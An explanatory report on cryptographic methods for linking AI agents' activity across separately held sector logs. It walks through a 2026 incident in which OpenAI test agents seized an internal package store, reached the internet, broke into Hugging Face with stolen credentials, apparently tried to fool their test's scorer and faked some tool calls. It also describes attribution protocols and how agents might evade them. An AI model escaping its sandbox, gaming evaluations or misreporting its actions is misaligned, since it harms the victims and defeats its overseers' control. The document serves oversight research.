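# Privacy-preserving computation for detecting AI plans across separately held logs

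## One plan spread over several logs, and why the logs are kept apart

Privacy-preserving computation is a family of mostly cryptographic techniques that let several parties compute a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data private. For instance, two hospitals could count the patients they have in common without showing each other any names. One proposed use is supervising AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction and are today usually built on a large language model. An agent can rent a server, obtain a phone number and open a payment account in one afternoon. If a different organization oversees each step, each sees something ordinary, and only someone who could see all three records would wonder what the steps were for.

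Here, an overseer is a body that supervises AI agents in one sector and holds, or can query, that sector's logs. The problem of joining separately held records is older than AI agents. Network defenders look for one intruder in the traffic of many firms, and banks look for one launderer among the customers of many banks. Most of the measurements come from those two fields, and it is often unclear whether they hold for AI agents.

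### What an agent log holds, and who holds it

An agent log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did and under which account or credential. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. A full description could cover the agent's functions and permissions, the state of its memory, the data and tools it could reach, its messages to other agents and a trace of its tool calls. The EU's AI Act requires much less. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require logging throughout a system's lifetime and retention for at least six months, but they prescribe no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation to other agents. Logs kept for only six months may also be deleted before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. These requirements apply only to high-risk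 systems, and the EU has deferred them to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for the rest.

The company that runs the language model behind an agent can see the agent's reasoning better than its actions. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that this provider logs the input, output, time, session identifier and account for every call to the model. The provider doesn't see what the agent's tools then do in the world. An affected organisation, such as a bank or a hosting firm, has records of the requests, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but nothing that identifies the provider or the session behind them. Chocron and colleagues conclude that neither side can trace the agent to an account from its own observations alone. If an operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside provider has a log.

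A sector regulator could in principle look across every organisation in its sector. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, however, it receives reports of serious incidents, which arrive after the harm. The existence of an overseer with ongoing access to a whole sector's agent logs is therefore partly an assumption, and much depends on it.

None of these logs has a field for the plan. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish a task, which is work that someone hands over, from a goal, which is the end the effort serves. Agents pursue goals, which take many steps. A cross-sector plan is a set of actions in several sectors that serve one goal, so no single log shows the goal. Overseers cannot search for a goal directly, but they can search for its traces: an identifier that appears in several places, steps in a suspicious order, or entries with similar purposes.

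### The Hugging Face incident from two sides

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had records of what happened, but until 20 July neither knew that the other's records described the same events.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with agents in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the internet and the rest of the company. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists a series of alerts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had brought the store down, responders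 found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July, found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, and were inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The next alert OpenAI lists came on 19 July. It concerned unusual account activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing connected it with Hugging Face at the time.

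Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and cut off the intruder's access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that its detection system raised the alarm by correlating several signals. Staff then reconstructed the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They could list the stolen credentials and describe a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but they did not know which model drove the agents. Hugging Face suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong. The main actor was an unreleased OpenAI research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself for a test. Hugging Face's log did contain one hint of the purpose. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets whose names and files pointed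 to ExploitGym and a related set of challenges, according to the company's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. The two companies' inquiries were not connected until 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside storage service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in, and that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. Two credentials, a hostname and an account name were enough to link the two cases. A value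 of this kind, which shows that entries in different logs belong to the same agent, account or task, is called a linking key. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the two companies' disclosures, published five days apart, as accounts of one intrusion from opposite ends.

The extent of the evidence on OpenAI's side became clear only in August. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents joined the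 attack. Even with access to the agents' reasoning, OpenAI and the researchers interpret the goal differently. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their test, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The incident is good evidence that two halves of a case can be held in separate places without anyone recognising them, but weaker evidence that overseers need cryptography. Each log was alarming by itself, which a well-hidden cross-sector plan would avoid, and both companies work in the same industry. Much of the delay also arose inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the technical report as showing that the company missed signals or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did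 not grasp the message board's significance in early July. It claims that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging its own tool in hindsight, but if it is right, a better reading of one log would have been enough to raise the alarm before the breach.

People made the match on 20 July by asking each other, without any protocol. Chocron and colleagues grant that investigators can handle single incidents this way, by combining platform records, infrastructure logs and legal process. But they object that each incident needs its own inquiry across organisations, with its own permissions and delays, and that agents may produce incidents faster than people can run inquiries. The match also depended on luck, because OpenAI's responders would have had little reason to compare lists if they had not come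 across those files.

### Whether to pool the logs

The simple solution is to copy every log into one database. This needs no special cryptography, and an analyst can ask any question about the data, including questions nobody thought of when it came in. An analyst who receives only the answers to fixed queries has little chance of catching a mistake like the one Wijk and colleagues made on their first visits to OpenAI. They thought the word "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages, referred to a stage in some collective project. On the third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name, and that a later agent of the same name had organised much of the work.

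The first reason not to pool the logs is that they contain personal data. An agent that books a clinic appointment and pays for it leaves records of someone's health and finances. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts the reuse of data for a purpose other than the original one, so a health overseer's right to hold a record does not automatically pass to a banking overseer. Pustozerova and colleagues count the GDPR among the requirements that any incident report must respect, and also mention intellectual property.

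The investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of how firms behave when trade secrets are at stake. OpenAI invited the researchers and, by their account, was very forthcoming, but they still did the work on its premises. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim snippets of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them into the public version and removed some quantitative detail. A firm this careful with researchers it had invited would be unlikely to send the same records to a database that its competitors' supervisors could search.

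Pooling logs also creates a target for thieves, because logs of agent activity often contain working credentials. Hugging Face ran its forensic analysis on an open-weight model on its own machines, at first because commercial providers' safety filters blocked the attack data. It later counted it as a benefit that neither the data nor the credentials had left its environment. On 19 July, the agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets from a single secrets-management service, which shows how much an intruder can take from a central store. Several experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried about leaks from incident reports and attacks on the reporting infrastructure.

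Pooling the logs also gives power to whoever holds them. A database that can be searched for any hidden plan can also be searched for a journalist's agent, or a rival's, and used to follow it from the bank to the clinic to the railway. Rules can forbid such searches, but they work only while the holder obeys them, and a later government can rewrite them. Short retention and stripped-down records reduce the other dangers considerably but help less here, because even a bare list of which agent touched which sector on which day reveals a lot about people's dealings.

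The size of the logs is a lesser obstacle. SC Media (2026) reported from the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI was using AI to help it parse more than 7 billion logs, all from one company's investigation. Bringing analysts to the data, as OpenAI did, avoids copying it. But Wijk and colleagues needed six days on site and about $400,000 of model usage to study one episode at one firm, so this approach would not suit six overseers with a question every day.

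### The trusted party that the methods imitate

Suppose all the overseers trusted one clerk. Each overseer *i* gives the clerk its log *L<sub>i</sub>*. The clerk computes the function they have agreed on, *f*(*L*<sub>1</sub>, …, *L<sub>n</sub>*), gives the result to those entitled to it, and forgets the rest, so nobody learns anything else. Cryptographers call this the ideal world. In the real world there is no such clerk, so the overseers exchange messages according to a protocol instead. Cryptographers judge the protocol by how closely it matches the ideal world.

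A protocol passes the test if, for any group of participants that an attacker might control, an algorithm called a simulator can produce a fake record of the protocol's messages using only that group's logs and the permitted answer. No feasible computation may be able to tell the fake record from a real one. The real messages then give the group nothing that it could not have worked out from its own logs and the answer. Because the simulator never uses the other overseers' logs, the group cannot extract those logs from the real messages.

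This standard doesn't cover two dangers, because both would exist even with the clerk. The first is output leakage, where the answer itself may reveal a good deal about the logs. The second is that the logs may contain false entries, which the clerk would use along with the true ones. Agents have already produced such entries. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although every case they saw was small.

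A protocol needs more computation and communication if it must withstand malicious parties as well as semi-honest ones. A semi-honest party follows every step but tries to learn more than it should. For example, a semi-honest health overseer would send all the right messages, but keep everything it received and search it later for the names of bank customers. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol. It might send malformed messages to provoke a revealing error, tell different partners different things, or quit once it has the answer but before the others do. Protecting against malicious parties takes extra checks or proofs, but these can't stop an overseer from submitting a false log, since the same lie would have fooled the clerk.

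Parties collude when they combine what they have seen. A protocol's guarantee holds only up to a certain number of colluders. For example, a protocol that requires an honest majority among six overseers guarantees security against two colluders but not three.

These definitions apply unchanged to agent logs. It is less certain that overseers will behave as the weaker definition assumes. Public bodies under legal supervision may well be semi-honest in normal times. But if an intruder takes over a body's machines, that body behaves like a malicious one, whatever its staff intend, and OpenAI's agents did take administrator control of a supporting system within OpenAI's research environment. A protocol meant to catch such agents should perhaps not assume that every participant's computers are still under their owner's control.

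### Six overseers and three queries

We use one invented case to compare the methods. Six overseers, each with its own log, supervise the cloud, telecoms, banking, electricity, health and transport. One million agents are active on a given day. An innocent agent appears in any given log with probability 0.1, independently of the other logs, so each log holds about 100,000 identifiers. About 53% of innocent agents (0.9<sup>6</sup>) appear in none of the six logs because they spent the day on something else, such as writing code. Ten of the million agents, or one in 100,000, pursue hidden plans.

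The figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of real agents. The most doubtful assumption is that an agent's appearance in one log is independent of its appearance in another. An agent that books train journeys will appear in both the transport and banking logs nearly every time, so some pairs of sectors would share more agents than the example assumes.

Query A finds the identifiers that appear in at least three logs. Its only input is the set of identifiers that each overseer holds. If *c*(*x*) is the number of logs that contain identifier *x*, the answer is every *x* with *c*(*x*) ≥ 3. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face ran a similar but smaller query by hand, with two parties, a threshold of two, and credentials and hostnames instead of agent identifiers.

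Query B selects those identifiers that rented servers, then obtained phone numbers, then opened payment accounts, all within six hours. If *t*<sub>C</sub>, *t*<sub>T</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> are the times of the three events in the cloud, telecoms and banking logs, a match requires *t*<sub>C</sub> < *t*<sub>T</sub> < *t*<sub>B</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>C</sub> ≤ 6 hours. The computation now has to handle each event's type and time as well as the identifier. The overseers' clocks also have to agree, which Pustozerova and colleagues list among the practical difficulties of recording incidents in distributed systems. The sequence would suit somebody setting up either a telephone fraud or an honest call centre. Because a person has to specify the pattern beforehand, a plan that ran through electricity, health and transport could satisfy Query A without ever matching Query B.

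Query C looks for entries that serve a similar purpose but share no identifier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in separate runs on different tasks, and many chose names for themselves. They happened to share credentials and a storage account. If each had used its own, a search for repeated identifiers would have found nothing linking the roughly 700 agents. Query C would have to compare what the entries were about, using a numerical measure of similarity and a cut-off above which two entries count as related. Choosing both takes judgement, and a cut-off low enough to connect a fraudster's server rental with the same fraudster's phone numbers may also connect many legitimate businesses.

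## What links an agent's entries in different logs

Cryptographic protocols can only compare what the logs contain. If the cloud log lists an agent under a customer number and the banking log lists the same agent under a card number, neither a protocol nor the trusted clerk could match the entries. Detection therefore depends first on a linking key. The candidates differ in who sees them, how long they last, and whether they identify a vendor (the company that hosts the model), an operator (whoever runs the agent), an agent or a task.

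| Candidate | Who sees it | How long it lasts | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Every service the agent contacts | Minutes to months | A machine or its hosting firm |
| Account name | The service that issued it | Until someone closes the account | An operator, within one service |
| API credential | The service that accepts it | Until it expires or someone replaces it | An operator, or a team that shares it |
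| Payment or phone number | The bank or phone company, and services that ask for it | Months or years | An operator |
| Standing agent identifier | Every service the agent shows it to | As long as the issuer keeps it valid | An agent |
| Task or session number | Services that receive it and pass it on | One task or session | A task, or part of one |

Network addresses appear in nearly every log, but Chocron and colleagues point out that an address leads at best to a hosting provider. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) objects more generally that tying an agent permanently to an address, a device or a model instance makes its identity depend on temporary conditions. An agent that moved to another server halfway through a plan would count as a new agent.

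Account names last longer but are rarely used outside the service that issued them. The same is true of API credentials, the secret strings that programs send to prove they may use a service, because each service normally issues its own. Credentials helped to link log entries in the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI's agents had stolen them, so both sides had copies. Many agents may also share one credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

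Payment and phone numbers appear in logs from different sectors because other services ask for them at sign-up. In Query B, the bank would probably record the phone number that the agent had obtained an hour earlier, which would link the banking and telecoms logs. But the agent rented its servers before it had that number, so the cloud log would need some other link, such as an older card. These numbers also identify whoever pays rather than the individual agent, so a company's 500 agents sharing one card would look like a single, very active agent.

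### Identifiers that match everything or nothing

A linking key can be too broad. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents declare themselves in a header on each web request, and its example header gives the agent as "claude/sonnet-4" and the person it represents as "user/anonymous". Suppose the million agents in our example came from five vendors and each log recorded only the vendor's name. All five names would appear in all six logs, so Query A would return every name and, in effect, flag every agent. The proposal also includes a token that links the agent to its user's existing credentials without revealing who the user is. This token could be a better key if it stayed the same across services.

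Operator-wide keys have a milder version of the same problem. If an operator runs 20 agents under one credential, and each agent appears in a given log with probability 0.1, the credential appears in that log with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. It would then appear in at least three of the six logs on 99.7% of days, so Query A would flag nearly every innocent operator of that size every day.

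A key can also be too narrow. If an agent opens a new session with each service, its entries carry a different session number in each of the six logs, so Query A would return nothing, even with ten hidden plans under way. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains why session numbers fail to link related entries even inside one organisation. Agents that work together start separate sessions in separate systems, a retry can start another session for the same task, and a flat session number cannot record that one agent passed part of its task to another.

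If a log doesn't record which task each action belongs to, analysts can't reliably work it out afterwards. Suppose two tasks run at once through the same tools, and the log contains one server rental and one phone purchase. Both actions may belong to the same task, or one may belong to each, and the log would be identical either way. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* states this as a formal proposition and concludes that systems must record an action's task when the action happens.

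*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an option between these extremes, partial identifiers, which are attributes that identify a group of agents but not a single one. Several together might narrow the group to one agent, but only if every log records the same attributes. The right key also depends on the plan. A key that identifies the agent would link the entries for a plan that one agent carries out alone. If an operator divides the work among five agents, only a key that identifies the operator or the shared task would connect their entries.

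### Agent identifiers in 2026

"The agent" is ambiguous. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running instance its own persistent identifier, so that investigators can attribute an action to one of several otherwise identical agents. However, linking log entries by this identifier alone would fail to connect the parts of a plan that an operator had spread over several instances.

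Some proposals therefore record several levels together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity record that lists the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, and the limits and validity period of its authority. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a signed credential that binds together an agent's developer, code, operator and deployment context. Overseers with records like these could run Query A once on agents and again on operators.

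Only seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) published stable IP address ranges and user-agent strings, the short text a browser or other program sends to describe itself to a website. Six explicitly used strings like Chrome's, together with home or local IP addresses. *FP-Agent* (2026) finds that websites cannot distinguish browsing agents from people by their IP addresses and user-agent strings.

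Only one agent in the index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Web Bot Auth, an emerging scheme for such signing, lets a website check a request's signature against a registered public key. The signatures are hard to forge, but the scheme is voluntary and not all agents take part. The signature on a ChatGPT Agent request also confirms only that the request came from that product. All of the product's users share that identity, so it is about as imprecise as the vendor's name for linking log entries. A valid signature doesn't show that a language model is at work either, since an ordinary script can use the same identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes.

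Standards bodies have only partly filled the gap. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and guidance documents in April 2026 and found none that covered an agent's identity from issue to retirement. They rated just one entry production-ready, the WIMSE/SPIFFE standards for identifying running processes, and the credentials issued under these standards are short-lived. The US standards institute NIST had published a concept paper without implementation guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes traceable identity among its principles and calls for unique, verifiable identifiers, along with credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer. If overseers matched log entries by credential, a plan that outlasted the credential would appear as two separate plans, so the logs also need to keep the underlying identifier.

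If every service can read an agent's permanent identifier, however, any two services could compare their lists and follow the agent's dealings without any overseer or protocol. An issuer could prevent this by giving each service a different pseudonym for the same agent, but the overseers would then need the issuer's help to match the pseudonyms.

### What common log formats leave out

An identifier is useful only if services record it in a form that others can read. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is the closest to a common format. It records work as timed steps called spans and groups them into traces. Its conventions for generative AI now cover agents, workflows and calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, but *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) lists their overall status as still "Development". *AgentTrace* (2026),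 a logging framework that can export to OpenTelemetry, gives every entry an event identifier, a trace identifier, a span identifier and a precise UTC time. These fields would be enough for Query B if all six overseers' logs included them and each service passed the trace identifier to the next.

W3C Trace Context, a web standard, lets each service pass a trace identifier to the next by attaching it to its request. Developers don't always use it, even within a single system. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five cooperating agents that each write their own log. Someone has to join those logs to follow a request, and could do so directly if the agents passed the trace identifier to each other. A bank has less reason than a cooperating agent to accept and store an identifier from a stranger's software.

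Without such links, a log may record the right action but not who initiated it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case where agent A hands a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. Even a full trace may not explain the action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that a span recording a call does not necessarily identify the human objective or authority behind the call.

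*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) measured how much the missing links matter for identifying the agent responsible for an incident, across 15 combinations of communication protocol and type of risk. Ordinary protocol logs had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 29.7%. The score rose to 95.5% when the records also linked the choice of a recipient to what the recipient received, what it did with it and what followed. This is strong evidence that a few linking fields can be more useful than a larger volume of records, but the extra fields came from purpose-built instrumentation, and six overseers would have to persuade many separate firms to add them.

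The formats also differ in what they capture. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) compared six formats from vendors and open projects on seven kinds of information needed to reconstruct a decision. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the agent's reasoning was a gap across the formats. The exact percentages mean little because the study was a small pilot in which one person classified one worked example per format, with no logs from real deployments.

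An agent's own record can also be incomplete. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentSpy* that when an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, its record lists only the command, not the files or hosts involved. If the receiving host belongs to another sector, its log will contain an entry with no match in the agent's record. Bühler and colleagues instead record every system call and network connection from outside the agent, and found no significant slowdown. This works only where someone controls the machine that runs the agent.

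Some evidence suggests that what organisations record matters more than how they combine it. Iyer (2026), in *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, trained detectors on 2,500 synthetic agent traces divided among five simulated organisations. One encoding used 26 symbols, mainly for attack-related wording and behaviour. The other used nine symbols for events such as a tool call or an error. Iyer measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless trace, so 0.5 is guessing. On tool hijacking, a type of attack absent from training, AUC rose from 0.39 with the first encoding to 0.85 with the second. On social engineering it fell from 0.78 to 0.67. Training the detectors jointly rather than separately changed AUC by no more than 0.02. The study supports agreeing on a vocabulary early, but it provides little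 evidence about cross-sector plans because the traces were artificial and Iyer did not spread plans over several organisations.

### One account written two ways

Even when both logs contain the key, its format may differ. An email address may be "Ops-Team@example.com" in one log and "ops-team@example.com" in the other, or a London phone number may be 020 7946 0958 in one and +44 20 7946 0958 in the other. A person reading both lists would see the match, but most protocols for private matching compare scrambled versions of the values, and changing one capital letter changes the whole scrambled value. The protocol then misses the match with no sign of an error, because nobody can look at the other list.

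The overseers therefore have to normalise their entries before the protocol starts, which means rewriting each value according to shared rules. They might put email addresses in lower case, write phone numbers in international form and convert times to UTC. They should also label each value with its type and issuer, so that customer 1042 at a bank doesn't match patient 1042 at a clinic.

Rewriting rules that are too aggressive merge different accounts. Some email providers ignore dots in an address, but deleting every dot would merge different people's accounts at providers that don't. Rewriting also can't fix some differences, such as when the bank holds a full card number and the cloud firm kept only a substitute code from its payment processor. The overseers can find many of these problems with little effort by first running their rules on invented records, which exposes no private data.

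### The agent attribution protocol

When no shared key exists, an investigator can sometimes create one. Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that traces an agent's visible behaviour back to its account at the model vendor. An authority acting on a victim's behalf places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. If the agent forwards that content to its model, the signal appears in the vendor's log next to the account.

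After a victim's report, the authority lists *n* possible signals suited to the situation and secretly picks a random set *K* of *k* signals from the list. It puts these in a chat reply, a web page or a file, and records the time *τ* when the agent read the content. It then sends the vendor *K*, a threshold *m* and a narrow time window, from *τ* − *δ* to *τ* + *δ*, that still allows for queues and inaccurate clocks. The vendor counts how many signals from *K* appear in the inputs of each session active in the window, and ranks the sessions that contain at least *m*. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or return the result to the authority.

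Getting a signal to the agent is easiest when it answers messages, since the authority can write to it. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave signals there. If the prediction is wrong, the authority misses the agent but doesn't produce a false match. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested this harder case.

The signals that link an agent's entries can be exact or semantic. An exact signal is a particular string, such as a random identifier, a filename or a case number, and one is enough to link entries if nobody else is using it. But ordinary processing can destroy it, as when speech recognition transcribes a reference code wrongly or an agent replaces old messages with a summary that omits the string. A semantic signal lies in the meaning, style or structure of the content, such as a caller's anger or the layout of a page,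 and a trained classifier can recognise it after the words have changed.

Many sessions share a semantic signal such as a caller's anger, so it can identify a session only in combination with other signals. Suppose each of five properties occurs independently in 10% of ordinary sessions. The chance that an ordinary session has at least three of the five is 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵, or about 0.9%. Real properties tend to occur together, so the true rate has to be measured.

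Chocron and colleagues tested chat, web and cyber agents. In the current version of their paper, the chat data are 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn conversations covering 41 everyday scenarios. For the web tests, they placed signals in 10,000 real pages and used about 200,000 unmarked pages for comparison. The cyber agent attempted 15 purpose-built security puzzles, with 300 unmarked sessions for comparison. The first four rows below come from an earlier version of the paper, which had somewhat different set-ups. All the rates are for agents whose operators did not interfere.

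| Test | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, exact | One string | About 100% | About 0% |
| Chat, semantic | 7 of 20 | About 100% | About 1% |
| Web, semantic | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | None in about 7,000 |
| Cyber, semantic | 1 of 5 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Cyber, semantic (current version) | 5 of 7 | 100% | 3.8% |

Chocron and colleagues report that they chose the classifier's sensitivity for the last row after seeing the results, so the figures in that row may be somewhat better than they should be. Attempts to evade the protocol lowered the attribution rates by widely different amounts in different settings, and often made the agents worse at their own tasks.

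Even these small error rates can produce many false matches when the window contains many sessions. At 1%, a window of 13,000 sessions would produce about 130 false matches alongside the right one. A test with no errors in 7,000 trials is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 2,300, which could mean more than 400 false matches among a million sessions. For semantic signals, the result is better understood as a shortlist for investigators than as an identification.

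Search time depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In tests with exact signals and 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, it grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text in the tokenised form that vendors already store was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. Semantic signals also require the vendor to run a classifier over each session and keep the classifier's inputs for a while. The tests covered far fewer sessions than the millions of concurrent sessions that Chocron and colleagues mention, but vendors could divide a search of that size among many machines.

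For detecting cross-sector plans, the protocol is useful mainly because it traces an anonymous agent to a vendor account. If the telecoms and banking overseers each traced a suspicious agent to the same account, they could use that account to link entries in their logs, even though neither log contained it before. But this only works if someone already suspects the agents. Chocron and colleagues also leave open how to combine results for campaigns that use several agents, sessions or accounts. The protocol cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model privately.

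The weak point is the vendor, which runs the search itself. This keeps unrelated sessions hidden from the authority, but the vendor sees the signals and the time window and so learns what the authority is investigating. The authority also has to trust the vendor to search every session and report what it finds. A vendor that wanted to protect a valuable customer, or itself, could see whose session matched and report nothing.

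With a private query, the vendor would compute on a hidden *K* and only the authority would see the result. Exact signals suit private set intersection, because the authority holds a few strings and the vendor holds the strings in its logs. For semantic signals, the vendor could openly score every session against all *n* properties, so only the choice of *K* would have to stay hidden, though this would require more computation. The vendor could then no longer suspend the account on its own initiative, since it wouldn't know which account had matched.

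With a private query, the vendor could still leave sessions out of the search, but it would have to choose which ones without knowing what the authority was looking for. The authority could check for omissions by running a few agents of its own through ordinary accounts and seeing whether their sessions turned up. Because the query would hide the signals, the vendor would find it much harder to tell these tests from real investigations.

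## Private set intersection: finding identifiers that several overseers hold

Suppose the logs do share a linking key in the same format. The cloud and banking overseers want to know which identifiers appear in both their logs, but neither wants to show the other its whole list. Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that lets parties learn which items their sets share and nothing about the rest.

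### Why hashed lists fail

A simpler idea is to exchange hashes of the identifiers. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, so two overseers could find the identifiers they share by comparing their lists of hashes. Nobody can feasibly run a good hash function backwards.

But an attacker who can try every possible input doesn't need to run the hash function backwards. An IPv4 address, the older and still very common kind of network address, has 32 bits, so there are only 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, timed the search on an ordinary laptop for *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019). Hashing every address with SHA-256, a standard hash function, took 2 minutes and 16 seconds, or two seconds if the attacker already knew the first of the address's four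 numbers. An attacker with many hashes to reverse could compute the full table once, store it in 128 GB and look up each hash.

Phone numbers have the same weakness. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote in a 2024 post that this kind of guessing takes seconds. Email addresses don't come from a short fixed list, but an attacker can hash all the addresses it has collected or can guess. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would match them to its users, and that Facebook learned in this way who was seeking counselling.

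Agent identifiers could be much harder to guess. If an issuer picked each one at random from 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, the ENISA laptop would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> seconds to try them all. Even so, the banking overseer could keep the cloud overseer's hashed list and, whenever it came across a new identifier, check whether that agent had been renting servers months before.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so outsiders cannot test guesses. ENISA recommends keyed hashes over plain ones for network addresses. But two overseers can compare keyed hashes only if they use the same key, and then each can test guesses against the other's list.

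### Matching two lists with two secrets

PSI avoids this by giving each overseer its own secret and scrambling every identifier with both secrets. The result must be the same whichever secret is applied first. Raising to a power works, because (*h*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*h*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup>. The overseers do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With a prime that large, nobody knows a feasible way to work out the secret power from the result.

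This example uses the prime 23, which is far too small to be secure. An agent in both logs has an identifier that hashes to 4. The cloud overseer's secret is 3 and the banking overseer's is 5. The cloud overseer computes 4³ = 64, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 18, to the banking overseer, which raises 18 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 3. The banking overseer computes 4⁵ = 1,024 and sends the remainder, 12, to the cloud overseer, which cubes it and also gets a remainder of 3. An identifier that hashes to 9 would end up as 6 in either order, so it would not match the first one.

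With full lists, the protocol has three steps:

1. The cloud overseer hashes each identifier, raises it to its secret power and sends the list.
2. The banking overseer raises each value to its own secret power and returns the list in the same order. It also sends its own identifiers, raised to its secret power and shuffled.
3. The cloud overseer raises the banking overseer's values to its own secret power and compares the two lists.

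The cloud overseer now knows which of its identifiers matched, because the list came back in order. It can share the result, or the two overseers can swap roles and run the protocol again. It can't test guesses about the banking overseer's unmatched identifiers without that overseer's secret. Both overseers should choose new secrets for every run. Otherwise, each could recognise the other's scrambled values from one run to the next and follow an agent without knowing its name. An overseer can still enter made-up identifiers, whichever secrets the two choose.

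Two-party PSI could have found the match between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026. If OpenAI had been comparing its hostnames every day with those from Hugging Face's investigations, the match would have appeared once Hugging Face added the hostname of OpenAI's package store to its list. However, nobody had a reason to set up this exchange between those two companies in particular, and someone would also have had to decide to include hostnames.

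### The oblivious pseudorandom function

Many PSI protocols arrange the same arithmetic slightly differently. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), one party holds the key and another holds an input. The input holder learns the output for its input but nothing about the key, and the key holder learns neither the input nor the output.

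The numbers from the example also work here. The cloud overseer hashes its identifier to 4, picks the random number 3 and sends 4³, or 18. The banking overseer holds the key, 5, and returns 18⁵, or 3. The cloud overseer then removes its random power by raising the returned 3 to the fourth power. This works because its random number times 4 is 12 and, for these numbers, a power of 12 has the same effect as a power of 1. The result is 12, which is 4⁵, the value it would have computed if it had known the key. It then hashes this value together with the identifier to get the output.

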